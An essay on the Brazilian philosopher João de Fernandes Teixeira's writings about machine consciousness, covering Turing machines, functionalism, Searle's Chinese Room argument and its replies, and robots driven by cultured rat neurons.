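# João de Fernandes Teixeira on machine consciousness, Searle's Chinese Room and functionalism

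## Teixeira, Turing and the idea of the mind as a program

João de Fernandes Teixeira is a Brazilian philosopher of mind who has written since 1990 on whether a computer could think or be conscious. Philosophy of mind studies what thoughts, sensations and consciousness are and how they relate to the body. Teixeira's work on machines largely concerns the ideas of Alan Turing and John Searle. Turing (1912–1954), an English mathematician, described the abstract device on which all digital computers are modelled. Searle, an American philosopher, argued in 1980, with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room, that running a program is not enough for understanding. Teixeira thinks Searle's argument succeeds against one model of the mind, but he does not conclude that artificial intelligence must fail.

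Teixeira took his first degree in philosophy at the University of São Paulo in 1977 and a master's in logic and philosophy of science at the State University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in 1982. He then took a doctorate at the University of Essex, in England. He taught at the Marília campus of São Paulo State University (UNESP) from 1982 to 1991 and joined the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar) in 1992. In 1998 he did postdoctoral work at Tufts University, near Boston, under Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who explains consciousness without an inner observer. These dates come from a note to Eduardo Camargo's review *O cérebro e o robô* (2014). Teixeira was also a visiting professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) when Ana Maria Guimarães Jorge interviewed him for *Como ler a filosofia da mente*, around 2008. He told her that one problem, the relation between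 mind, brain and consciousness, had driven all this work.

His first book was *O que é inteligência artificial* ("What Is Artificial Intelligence", 1990; second edition 2017). He wrote it on his return from Essex, for young readers and without technical vocabulary. In the preface to the second edition, he said that the questions had changed little in more than twenty years. The article *Robots, intencionalidade e inteligência artificial* (1991) already criticised the functionalist model of the mind as a basis for building robots.

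*Cérebros, máquinas e consciência* ("Brains, Machines and Consciousness", 1996) is a collection that Teixeira edited. It includes Cléa Regina de Oliveira Ribeiro's Portuguese translation of Searle's 1980 paper, which a Brazilian journal reprinted in 2021 as *Mentes, cérebros e programas*. The editors of the reprint name Teixeira as the organiser of the 1996 volume but mention no chapter by him. It is unclear what, if anything, he wrote in it, so the collection is poor evidence for his own views.

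Teixeira's *Mentes e máquinas* ("Minds and Machines", 1998) is an introduction to cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computing and neuroscience. Saulo de Freitas Araújo (1999), in *Mentes e Máquinas, ou o que tem a Inteligência Artificial a nos dizer*, divides the book into three parts, covering the mind as software, then connectionism (modelling the mind with networks of simple units inspired by neurons), then newer work on robots and artificial life. Teixeira also published *Algoritmicidade e intuição* in 1998, on whether all thought follows rules. Another article, *A Teoria da Consciência de David Chalmers*, discusses the Australian philosopher's 1996 book. Teixeira's later books include *Filosofia e ciência cognitiva* (2004), *Como ler a filosofia da mente* (2008), *O cérebro e o robô* (2015) and *O pesadelo de Descartes* (2018).

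### A machine that adds

Turing devised his machine in the 1930s to settle a problem in mathematics, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Teixeira asks the reader to picture a machine with only two parts, a long paper tape divided into squares and a fixed marker. The tape can move left or right past the marker, which reads the symbol in the square in front of it and can erase that symbol or print another.

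His example is the sum 2 + 3. A row of strokes represents each number, with one stroke per square, and the marker starts at the plus sign.

| Instruction | Tape afterwards | Square at the marker |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | I I + I I I | third |
| Erase the plus sign | I I _ I I I | third |
| Print a stroke in the same square | I I I I I I | third |
| Pull the tape two squares to the right | I I I I I I | first |
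| Erase the stroke | _ I I I I I | first |

Five strokes remain. The recipe is specific to this sum, because with 4 + 3 the tape would have to move four squares. A machine that adds any two numbers needs a conditional instruction: keep moving while there is a stroke at the marker, and at the first blank go back one square and erase. Turing's machines do this by making each step depend on the symbol at the marker and the machine's internal state.

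A list of instructions of this kind is an "effective procedure", or algorithm. It is finite and unambiguous, specifies what to do at each step, and guarantees a result. According to Teixeira, Turing demonstrated that a computer can carry out any task that can be put in this form. Strictly, Turing proved that one machine can imitate every other machine of his type. The further claim, that such machines capture everything we would call a step-by-step procedure, is a thesis that nearly everyone accepts, but it has no proof because "procedure" in the everyday sense has no exact definition.

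Arithmetic is only a small part of thinking, so Teixeira uses writing to explain how a machine could handle the rest. We express thoughts in sentences, and sentences consist of characters, of which he counts 256, including digits and punctuation. Eight yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, can identify any character, so a string of eight 0s and 1s can represent it, and a row of switches can represent the string. Circuits can then imitate elementary logic. In a circuit for "the sun is shining and the afternoon is lovely", a lamp lights only if both switches are closed, just as the sentence is true only if both halves are true.

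None of this shows that people think in the same way, and Teixeira raises this doubt himself. He writes that if the mind does not work like this, it makes no sense to speak of artificial intelligence.

### Mind and brain, program and machine

He comes to the comparison by way of an old quarrel. Dualism, the doctrine of René Descartes that mind and body are two different substances, cannot easily explain how an immaterial thought moves an arm. Some philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries replied that it does not. Mental and physical events run side by side like two clocks, which somebody wound at the same moment and which always agree without any link between them. The price is a God who sets the clocks. Materialism, which identifies thought with the brain, hardly satisfies Teixeira either, on the ground that physics has itself dissolved the solid matter that materialists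 appeal to. (This is a weak complaint, since a materialist can say that thinking is something neurons do without waiting for a final theory of matter.)

A Turing machine has its own duality between its abstract instructions and the physical states it passes through in following them. Researchers in artificial intelligence proposed that mental states relate to brain states as the instructions relate to the physical states, or as software relates to hardware. Teixeira finds the proposal helpful because the machine gives an exact correlation between two kinds of description that requires neither a God to arrange it nor a soul. He says in the book's introduction that building a thinking machine would amount to saying that thought can be recreated without a soul.

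He supports the comparison by noting that one computer can run many programs and one program can run on many different computers. Trying to reduce a program to the hardware it runs on would therefore be pointless, although every program needs some hardware to run. He wants a model in which the mind likewise depends on the body but is autonomous from it.

However, Leibniz's clocks and the computer are less alike than the shared word "correlation" suggests. The clocks were separate mechanisms, but a computer running a program is a single mechanism that engineers can describe in terms of either instructions or voltages. There is therefore no second series of events for God to keep in step with the first.

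Something counts as a Turing machine because of how its operations are organised. The tape may be paper or magnetic, and relays or chips may replace tape and marker altogether; in the 1998 article Teixeira adds scraps of paper and empty beer cans. If minds stand to brains as programs stand to machines, then a system could have something like mental states without having a brain like ours. Intelligence, he writes, "does not depend on the existence of something like living matter", but results from organising instructions, or filling functions, in particular ways. In 2018 he returned to the point, presenting it as Turing's proposal that thought is the mechanical ordering of symbols and that circuits imitating the brain's activity could produce it.

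The conclusion depends on its conditional premise. Teixeira insists that he is drawing an analogy, not claiming that people work exactly as Turing machines do. He adds that the analogy does not show whether mental states consist of a non-physical substance and does not settle whether mind and brain are identical. He suggests that we may not need to settle the question of identity if we have a bridge between mind and brain. He calls the recreation of intelligence the great project of the field, "or perhaps the great dream".

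### Functionalism and strong AI

Two theses grew out of this comparison, and much confusion about Teixeira comes from running them together.

Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever material carries it. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, worry and the wish that it would stop. As Araújo points out, functionalism does not commit anyone to a separate mental substance. A narrower version, the computational model of mind, adds that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules.

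Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. In his formulation, it holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. He contrasts it with weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind, and he has no objection to weak AI.

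One can accept functionalism and reject strong AI. A functionalist may think that the relations that make up a belief include perceiving and acting on the world, which no program can provide by itself. A functionalist may also deny that the relevant organisation consists of rules and symbols. To arrive at strong AI, a functionalist must add that a program can capture all the relations that matter and that running it brings them about.

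Teixeira does not always separate functionalism from the computational model this sharply. When he described the functionalism of the 1970s to Jorge, he took it to mean that the mind is the brain's software and that the underlying material can vary indefinitely, so his notebook computer might acquire a mind if it had the right software. This description combines functionalism with the computational model and comes close to strong AI. He went on to call this combined view exaggerated.

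### Is all thought algorithmic?

If the mind is a program, every kind of human thinking must have an algorithm. A single exception would cast doubt on this model. Teixeira goes through the possible exceptions in his 1998 article.

One is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no machine can tell in every case which will happen. If such a machine existed, one could build a second machine that takes the description of any program, uses the first to check whether that program stops when given its own description, and then does the opposite. Given its own description, the second machine would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the first machine cannot exist. Teixeira infers that only intuition can tell us whether a program will halt. The theorem does not support this inference, because it rules out only a single mechanical method that works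 for every program. Machines can settle many individual cases, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people can settle the rest.

The other candidate is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine can list, has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. In 1961 the English philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a conscious being can deal with such statements by reflecting on its own performance, whereas a machine would need an extra part. The physicist Roger Penrose reworked the argument in 1989 and looked for non-algorithmic processes in quantum physics. Dennett, among others, rejected the argument. Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 passage that Teixeira quotes, he wrote that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about numbers that the human mind cannot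 decide either, and the second possibility is compatible with the computational model.

(Teixeira's history slips at one point. He treats Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whole-number solutions of equations, as the same thing as the decision problem that Turing attacked, which concerns the provability of statements in logic.)

Teixeira's own contribution draws on computational complexity, the study of how much time algorithms need. Hans Bremermann had argued in 1977 that physics limits every possible computer, since no signal between its parts travels faster than light and each switching operation takes time. Some problems are therefore "transcomputable", meaning that an algorithm exists but no improvement in hardware would let it finish in useful time. A run might last as long as the age of the universe. The same limit applies to the brain if it is a physical system. Teixeira supposes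 that some problems thought to be undecidable are really transcomputable, and that mathematical intuition sometimes answers them at once. A mind that did this by algorithm would process information faster than the speed of light allows. Part of our mental activity would then lack the characteristics of physical systems, so mind and brain would have to be different.

He offers this as speculation, though he also calls it a strong argument. It needs an example of a transcomputable problem that people nevertheless solve at a glance, and he gives none. People may answer quickly and correctly by using a shortcut that works in that case, and a computer could use the same shortcut. Ten years later he described himself to Jorge as a materialist who refuses to reduce the mind to the brain, which is hard to reconcile with a mind that isn't limited by the speed of light.

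### Judging by behaviour

Turing approached the question more directly. In Teixeira's account, Turing asks us to imagine a machine disguised so well that it looks human, which answers questions, does sums and generally behaves so that nobody can tell it from a person. He then asks whether we would have any reason to deny that it thinks. In the test Turing published in 1950, appearance does not count, because the judge exchanges typed messages with someone out of sight, but the principle is the same.

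It rests on an argument about other people. We cannot observe their thinking, so we credit them with thoughts because of what they do and say. If a machine does and says the same, consistency requires us to credit it with thoughts too. Turing answered the objection that thinking requires a soul by saying that God could give a computer one, and that denying this would limit God's power. Teixeira reports these arguments with some sympathy but remarks that Turing seems to have missed how difficult the question is. One can resist the argument about other people, for instance, by saying that behaviour is not our only evidence about them. They also have bodies and brains like ours, and each of us knows from our own case that such a brain comes with thoughts.

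ELIZA, a 1960s program, shows how little may lie behind convincing conversation. It broke up the sentence a person typed and fed the parts to a script. With one script, it answered like a psychoanalyst seeing a patient for the first time. Critics called it a trick of memory. Teixeira leaves open whether it was a genuine artificial psychoanalyst and says only that it imitated a psychoanalyst's talk very convincingly.

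Teixeira reports an objection to Turing's criterion based on a CD player. It plays Bach and Beethoven just as a musician does, yet nobody would say that it does so intentionally, and nobody applauds it at the end. This is a weak objection to the test itself, because a CD player cannot take a request or answer a question about the piece and would fail within seconds. It works better against the test's underlying assumption that the same performance always deserves the same explanation. Teixeira turns next to Searle's Chinese Room, which is harder to dismiss because its occupant answers questions as well as a native speaker would.

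## The Chinese Room and the limits of functionalism

Searle designed the Chinese Room with programs like Roger Schank's in mind. In the 1970s Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote software that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stock of general information about what happens in restaurants.

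Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, attacked both claims of strong AI as applied to such programs: that they understand stories, and that they explain how people do. (Teixeira attributes both claims to Schank himself, although Searle says in a note that Schank need not be committed to them.)

### The argument

Searle imagines himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside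 his performance looks the same in both languages, although he understands only the English stories.

The Brazilian writer André Sathler Guimarães puts the argument in three steps in *Uma resposta funcionalista ao argumento do quarto chinês de Searle* (2010):

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
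3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Step 1 only states what strong AI means, so the argument depends on whether step 2 is true, which the room is meant to support. Searle argues that a program works on the form of symbols and never on their meaning, and that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". Better rules would not help, because a person could follow those too without understanding anything.

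Searle also makes a broader argument in the 1980 paper. He assumes, as an empirical matter, that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something. He takes the Chinese Room to show that running a program is never sufficient by itself. He infers that the brain does not produce intentionality by running a program. He also concludes that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which a programmer cannot supply just by writing programs.

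This leaves more room for thinking machines than Searle's reputation suggests. He says that we are such machines ourselves, that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that a different chemistry might also work. He sees "very strong arguments" only against a machine whose operation consists solely in manipulating formal symbols. (The Portuguese translation in the anthology that Teixeira edited reverses this sentence, so that Searle appears to deny that there are strong arguments.)

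### Teixeira's version and intrinsic intentionality

In *O que é inteligência artificial*, Teixeira has Searle think of the argument on a flight to a conference in California. Searle's hamburger becomes a sandwich made with stale bread. The room has no doors or windows, only two hatches in opposite walls, and its occupant speaks only Portuguese and works from a table of rules. Teixeira describes the experiment as a simulation in reverse, in which a person does the computer's job. He compares the occupant with a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and happens to produce *Hamlet*. The comparison is poor, as he half admits, because the monkey has no table of rules. The case is hard to dismiss because the occupant gets the answers right every time.

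Teixeira also takes Searle to have shown that Schank's programs do not simulate understanding. But Searle grants that they simulate it. He denies that a simulation, however good, produces the thing it simulates, and remarks that nobody expects a simulated storm to leave us wet.

The occupant lacks what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. Franz Brentano, who revived the word "intentionality" from medieval philosophy in the nineteenth century, used it for the mind's direction upon an object and thought that no physical system could have it. Searle agrees that intentionality is the mark of the mental but holds that a physical organ, the brain, produces it. He says little about the idea in his 1980 paper, so in the 1991 article Teixeira relies on Searle's later writings. A fear or a desire is about its object without anyone having to interpret it, whereas ink on paper refers to a cathedral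 only because people with thoughts about cathedrals use it that way. The intentionality of words therefore derives from that of people, and a computer's output has meaning only in this derived sense. On Searle's view, which he calls biological naturalism, intrinsic intentionality belongs to our biology as much as digestion or the circulation of the blood.

In his introductory book, Teixeira asks whether Searle, by tracing intentionality to the chemistry of the brain, has merely built another puzzle out of obscure concepts. The complaint is fair, since Searle says that the brain produces intentionality but does not explain how. It does not affect step 2, however, because a person can be sure that the room's occupant understands no Chinese without having a theory of what understanding consists of.

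### Are we opaque to ourselves?

The reply Teixeira sets out at greatest length, in both texts, extends Turing's argument about other people from thinking to understanding. A person may say that he understands a text, but a programmer could make a machine produce the same statement. Much of our own mental life is routine and perhaps as blind as shuffling symbols. Introspection does not help either, because it does not show us how our brains work. "We are, in large part, opaque to ourselves", Teixeira writes. We would then have no better grounds for saying that a computer understands nothing than for saying the same of ourselves.

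In 1991 he attributes this reply to philosophers sympathetic to artificial intelligence and calls the dispute inconclusive. In the book he adds that one could say much more to refute the Chinese Room, but he doubts any counter-argument would make us give up the feeling that we have something machines lack.

Searle had already answered the part about other people. He says the question is what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. It cannot be merely a program with the right output, because the room has both without understanding. Searle can say this because he imagines himself as the occupant, so nobody has to infer from the occupant's behaviour whether he understands Chinese. He knows that he does not, just as he knows that he understands English.

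The point about opacity does not undermine this. A person can know what the word "hamburger" means without knowing how their brain recognises it. Teixeira's reply conflates knowing whether one understands with knowing the mechanism. Opacity matters more if the understanding might belong to something other than the occupant's conscious self, because his sincere report would then not settle the question.

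### The system and the robot

Supporters of the systems reply concede that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they say he is only part of a system that does, along with the rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. If his opponents answer that a Chinese-understanding subsystem has formed in him, Searle replies that it knows only which squiggle follows which, whereas the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

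This last charge is fair, but it applies to Searle as well. Strictly, the man's failure to understand Chinese does not imply that nothing in him understands it. The inference is persuasive because it is hard to believe that memorising a rule book could create a second mind. Still, no one could memorise a program able to pass for a native speaker, so our intuition about what would happen if someone did is weak evidence.

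Supporters of the robot reply instead propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected with the things they stand for. Searle first responds that they have already conceded that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

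Guimarães grants that the computer does not understand, adds that the man in the room does not either, and concludes that the problem is irrelevant to artificial intelligence. But Searle's argument already assumes that the man does not understand Chinese, and the same man does understand English. If Guimarães means only that engineers can build useful machines without settling whether the machines understand, he is right, but Searle never denied that.

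### Right about one model of the mind

Teixeira's contribution in the 1991 article is to limit what the Chinese Room refutes. He writes that Searle's criticism "can be considered correct" given the model of mind it targets. He calls this model functionalism and says it prevailed until the mid-1980s, though his description shows that he means its computational version. Testing Searle's argument therefore requires testing the model, which Teixeira does by asking whether a robot built on that model could represent the world around it.

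Searle himself set no such limit. He says his argument applies to any Turing machine simulation of mental phenomena, and some of his functionalist opponents want to take the robot's body into account. Teixeira therefore needs separate arguments for his restriction, and he offers three cases.

They share a robot modelled on a human adult, with sensors feeding a central processor. The processor turns incoming data into internal states, which mix with states produced by its own activity. Teixeira calls the processor a dark chamber because it has no access to the origin of its states. Without prior programming, it must determine from a state's content alone whether the state represents something outside. He says that the brain is in the same position, which is an awkward admission because brains evidently can tell the difference.

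A robot that had no childhood could be given implanted memories of one, stored as sentences or images, as in the film *Blade Runner*. It could then answer questions about its past convincingly. According to Teixeira, these only seem to be memories, because the robot cannot tell the images from imagination or from states about the present. Putting a sentence in the past tense does not make it refer to anything that happened. Human memories differ, he says, because they preserve part of a causal link with the events that produced them.

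The causal link explains why implanted memories are not real ones, but requiring it would also rule out a person's implanted memories. A robot that had worked for ten years and kept records of what its sensors picked up would have the link, whether or not it processed symbols. People cannot check such links by introspection either, which is why they sometimes "remember" things they only imagined. The case counts against counterfeit memories, but not against machines in general or even central symbol processors.

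A veridical hallucination is a visual experience that happens to match the scene in front of a person but is not caused by it. Teixeira imagines a blindfolded person whose brain a surgeon stimulates so that he "sees" exactly the landscape before him. Teixeira then considers two ways of giving a robot sight. In the first, the programmer fixes in advance every step of a walk from the centre of Paris to the Eiffel Tower, together with all the images along the way. The programmer would then play the same role as the surgeon, and the camera would be superfluous. In the second, the robot has only general goals and uses its camera to find its own way. Teixeira thinks that this robot would not perceive the scenes either. They would cause its images, but it could not tell which of its inner images came from the camera, so even if it succeeded completely, it would be adapting "blindly", like the man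 in the Chinese Room.

Teixeira is right about the first robot but asks too much of the second. Its images change with the scene, a dependence the blindfolded patient lacks. If perceiving also required the ability to rule out a perfectly matching hallucination, people would not perceive either. A robot can also test its states, for instance by turning its head and checking whether the image shifts as it should. Teixeira excludes such methods by forbidding prior programming, but he does not explain why a robot should have to start with less than a newborn animal. Any processor that receives contents without any indication of their origin would face the same difficulty, including a network of artificial neurons, so this case gives no special reason to abandon symbols.

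Finally, Teixeira asks whether a robot could think "I am here". He draws on philosophers who hold that the most basic thoughts, which they call *de re* (Latin for "of the thing"), get their meaning partly from the thinker's surroundings. I can think about London from anywhere by recalling Oxford Street and the towers of Parliament, but a thought that also places me in London requires my body to be there. (*De re* thoughts don't generally require this, since I can have one about an absent friend, so Teixeira's point really concerns words like "here".) A programmer could write "I am here" into the robot's central program, but the sentence might carry no information about the robot's position, because no description or image stored in the program can determine which place "here" refers to.

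This case does damage the computational model. A "you are here" arrow on a station map means a different place in each station, although the ink is the same. If meaning can vary while the symbols stay the same, the program alone does not determine it. But the robot, unlike its program, always has a location. If its sensors track its position and "here" guides its movements accordingly, it has the connection with its surroundings that Teixeira says the thought requires.

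The case also gives Teixeira a reason to disagree with Searle, who thinks that connecting a computer to the world adds nothing. If surroundings help give thoughts their meaning, the connection might supply part of what the computer lacked, as supporters of the robot reply maintain.

### Connectionism and the question of life

Teixeira denies that these obstacles doom artificial intelligence. He compares those who think they do with people in the nineteenth century who said that nobody would reach the moon. He presents this as a disagreement with Searle, but Searle denied only that running a program is enough for thinking, and he allowed that a man-made machine might think. The real difference is that Teixeira, in 1991, expected researchers to succeed with a new model of the mind and to give up the old one, including the Turing machine and the basic assumptions of traditional functionalism.

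The new model was connectionism. As Araújo explains in his review of *Mentes e máquinas*, a connectionist network has no explicit rules for transforming symbols. It consists of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. A single unit is not a symbol, but many together can represent something. Teixeira hoped such networks would accommodate knowledge that comes before sentences and concepts, the kind that "I am here" seems to need. He summed up the approach in the slogan that the brain is the best metaphor for the mind.

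Searle had already considered something close to this. His critics imagined a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, with many processes running in parallel. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man in the room open and close the valves according to his English instructions. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If Searle's reply works, it also works against a connectionist network running on an ordinary computer, and Teixeira does not answer it in the 1991 article. His new model may represent the world better than the old one and still be open to Searle's objection.

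In *Mentes e máquinas* he reported a different objection from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that networks cannot model complex thought or language because their units are not symbols and do not combine by rules of syntax. Later developments have favoured Teixeira on this point. In the introductory book he had used translation to show how far machines were from grasping meaning. The Portuguese word *linha* can mean a railway line or a sewing thread, and he asked how a machine that stores words as 0s and 1s could tell which was meant from the context. Today's language models, which are very large neural networks, routinely choose the right sense from the surrounding text, though Searle's question of whether they understand what they translate still applies.

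Teixeira is more hesitant at the end of the same book's last main chapter, where he describes theorists who hold that meaning arises from organisms' interaction with their environment over the whole history of evolution. If they are right, he says, researchers will have to revise their programme or even abandon it. They can imitate the features of a living being, but life, history and evolution "perhaps never could be recreated in a laboratory". This is not his own verdict, because it depends on a supposition he attributes to others, and on the next page he writes that the criticisms do not mean the project must fail. He looks forward to new computer architectures and to models inspired by biology, much as he does in the article. The argument from evolution is also incomplete. Evolution produced minds, but that does not show that nothing else could, and a robot can have a history of interaction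 with its surroundings without having evolved.

### A functionalism with the brain put back

By the late 2000s, when Jorge interviewed him, Teixeira was calling his position non-reductive materialism. He explained that the rules and strategies of chess do not reduce to the chemistry of the board and pieces, yet there would be no game without some material to represent them. The mind likewise needs a material basis but does not reduce to the brain. He insisted that this is not dualism.

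He acknowledged that functionalists in the 1970s had held much the same view, though he thought they exaggerated the importance of software alone. He said that almost nobody defended this any longer and that philosophers could no longer ignore the brain's part in producing the mind. But he also objected to neuroscientists who seemed to think that only creatures with brains like ours could think or be conscious. That would be like saying that birds can fly but aeroplanes cannot, because aeroplanes are made of metal.

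The two comparisons lead to different conclusions. Chess can be played with ivory, bottle tops or marks on paper, so it supports the old functionalism that he was criticising. Flight is a better model for his view. Aeroplanes need neither feathers nor muscle, but they need wings that generate lift, and describing flight does not produce it. He saw a new functionalism of this sort emerging where robotics meets neuroscience. He told Jorge that robotics had shown that simulating intelligent behaviour takes specific devices, and that such behaviour is not exclusive to human brains.

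This position is closer to Searle's than Teixeira's tone in 1991 suggests. Both men now held that software is not enough, that the physical system matters, and that something other than a human brain might suffice. They still differed over what the system must achieve. Teixeira spoke of devices that simulate intelligent behaviour, while Searle required that the system have the power to produce understanding, which behaviour does not guarantee.

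## Two later answers to Searle: running programs and living neurons

In his 1991 article on robots, Teixeira accepted Searle's criticism of the computational model of mind. Thirty years later, in *Uma nota sobre o argumento do quarto chinês de John Searle*, Teixeira (2021) concludes that we can discard the Chinese Room as an objection to artificial intelligence. One of his arguments comes from David Chalmers, who accuses Searle of confusing a program with its execution. Another is based on robots with living brain cells.

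### A recipe is not a cake

The implementation of a program is the running of its instructions in a physical system. When a computer runs a program, each symbol corresponds to a physical state of the machine, such as a voltage, and these states cause one another. Teixeira considers Chalmers's objection one of the most convincing that anyone has made to Searle. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A program by itself is purely formal and has no causal powers.
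2. A running program is a physical process with causal powers of its own.
3. A physical process can have properties that its formal description lacks.
4. Therefore, the fact that programs are purely formal does not show that running one is a meaningless process.

Teixeira uses the example of a cake recipe. Someone has to follow the recipe with real ingredients to get a cake. He says Searle criticises the recipe as if it were the cake.

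The comparison exposes a flaw in a common short version of Searle's argument, in which the conclusion that no running program has a mind rests on three premises: programs have only syntax, minds have semantics, and syntax is not enough for semantics. By the same reasoning, nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe, because recipes have only syntax, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not enough for crumbliness.

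We therefore cannot infer that running a program is a meaningless process just because the program is formal. But this does not show that any running program understands anything, since toasters also have causal powers. To show that, Chalmers needs what he calls computational sufficiency, which the philosopher Frances Egan explains as the idea that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Teixeira does not argue for this idea in the article.

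The objection is also much weaker against the thought experiment than against the short version of the argument. Unlike a recipe, the man in the room carries out instructions: he reads them, moves the paper and produces the answers. He is therefore implementing the program, yet he still understands no Chinese. In a later interview, Searle referred to the "implemented computer program" and said that its syntax was not sufficient for thinking. Chalmers can reply that the understanding belongs to the whole process and not to the man, but this is the systems reply again, and the recipe analogy adds nothing to it.

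In 1980, Searle had already granted that a particular realisation of a program might have causal powers, but he called them irrelevant because another realisation of the same program could lack them. One of his examples was a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of pebbles, which Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, had described. If a brain running a program understands and pebbles running the same program do not, the program cannot explain the difference.

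The cake example even supports Searle, because a cook who follows the recipe with sawdust will not make anything edible. But 2 + 3 makes 5 whether one adds with strokes, beads or voltages. The disagreement is about whether understanding depends on its ingredients, like the taste of a cake, or only on organisation, like a sum.

### Is there a program in the machine?

Searle later added a thesis that bears directly on Chalmers's objection, although Teixeira writes that Searle has not changed his argument since the 1980s. Carvalho (2021), writing in the same issue of the journal, explains that Searle denies that syntax is intrinsic to physical objects, just as he denies that semantics is intrinsic to syntax. A computer has mass whether or not anyone weighs it, but one voltage counts as 0 and another as 1 only because people use them that way. If Searle is right, a machine runs a program only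 relative to an observer, and programs cannot explain how minds arise, because somebody with a mind must already be interpreting the voltages as symbols. Teixeira reports Searle's view that observers attribute understanding to computers, but he does not mention Searle's later view that observers attribute the program to them too.

According to Egan, Searle and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam make a more extreme claim, that every physical system implements every computation. With enough ingenuity, one could pair the successive states of a wall with the steps of any program, so strong AI would imply that walls have minds.

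Chalmers (2012) responds with a stricter definition of implementation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. A system's physical states must cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, including in situations that do not arise. For example, a machine that adds by moving along a tape until it meets a blank would have moved one square further if the tape had held one more stroke. The wall has no such reliable pattern, because somebody matched its states to the program afterwards.

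This is a good answer to the extreme claim, because the causal pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it, even if the labels "0" and "1" are ours. But the pattern does not give the symbols a meaning.

The British philosopher Margaret Boden tried to take that further step in 1988. She argued that a running program makes things happen, for instance by writing data to memory, and that this gives the machine a "toe-hold" on semantics. Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues reply in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room* that a processor understands its program no more than a stream understands its flow downhill, since both merely obey physical laws. That reason is not enough, because neurons obey physical laws too. But Boden's suggestion is too broad as it stands, since streams also make things happen, and she would have to say which causal processes carry meaning and why.

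### Robots with rat neurons

Teixeira's other argument starts from Searle's biological naturalism, the view that the brain produces mental states and that these states are also higher-level features of the brain. If brains produce minds, Teixeira reasons, a machine with a brain could have a mind. Lyra, Mograbi and El-Hani (2016), in *O Naturalismo Biológico de Searle e a Relação Mente-cérebro*, object that biological naturalism leads to property dualism, on which the brain has mental properties that do not reduce to physical ones, though Searle rejects that label.

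He starts from the work of Kevin Warwick at the University of Reading, in England. In *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain*, Warwick, Xydas and colleagues (2010) took tissue from the cortex of rat embryos, separated the cells with enzymes and grew them in a dish with an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes in its base. Within an hour the neurons began to extend towards neighbouring cells, and after a week the first electrical signals appeared. Each culture contained roughly 100,000 neurons and stayed highly active for about three months. Press figures for the number of neurons varied. Gawrylewski, in *A robot with a real brain*, gave 50,000 to 100,000, and Strickland (2008), in *Rat Neurons Build a "Biological Brain" for a Robot*, gave some 300,000.

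The culture stayed in its dish and controlled a small wheeled robot by radio. The robot drove forward in a pen until its sonar detected a wall about 30 centimetres away. The system then sent an electrical pulse to one electrode, and the robot turned if neurons near a second electrode fired. The researchers chose this pair because neurons near one electrode already responded to pulses at the other more than 60% of the time. They counted a turn as "meaningful" if the firing followed the pulse within 100 milliseconds. Over more than 100 trials, an average of 46% of turns were meaningful, compared with 95% when a simple electronic circuit replaced the culture. The culture's other turns came from spontaneous firing.

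Teixeira writes that successful behaviour strengthens the connections between the neurons and creates memories. Warwick and colleagues were more cautious. To their surprise, the robot had seemed to get better at avoiding walls during the tests, but they were still investigating whether they could repeat the observation.

Teixeira also says that these hybrids meet the necessary conditions for thinking and being conscious, and that they are a form of symbolic artificial intelligence. The experiments support neither claim. On Searle's view, living tissue is not enough for consciousness, since a stomach is alive too, and nobody had written a program for the neurons to run. The firing meant "turn" only because the researchers had set up the system to treat it that way, and they could have connected it to a lamp instead. In Searle's terms, the firing had only derived meaning, because its meaning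 came from the researchers.

### A human brain in a robot's body

Teixeira relies more on what might come after these robots than on the robots themselves. He expects researchers to use human neurons donated after death. The use of human neurons was less distant than he suggests, because *A cultured human neural network operates a robotic actuator* (2009) had already described neurons from human stem cells operating a small robot. A small donation might take years to grow into an adult brain, while an intact brain would probably preserve many of the donor's memories.

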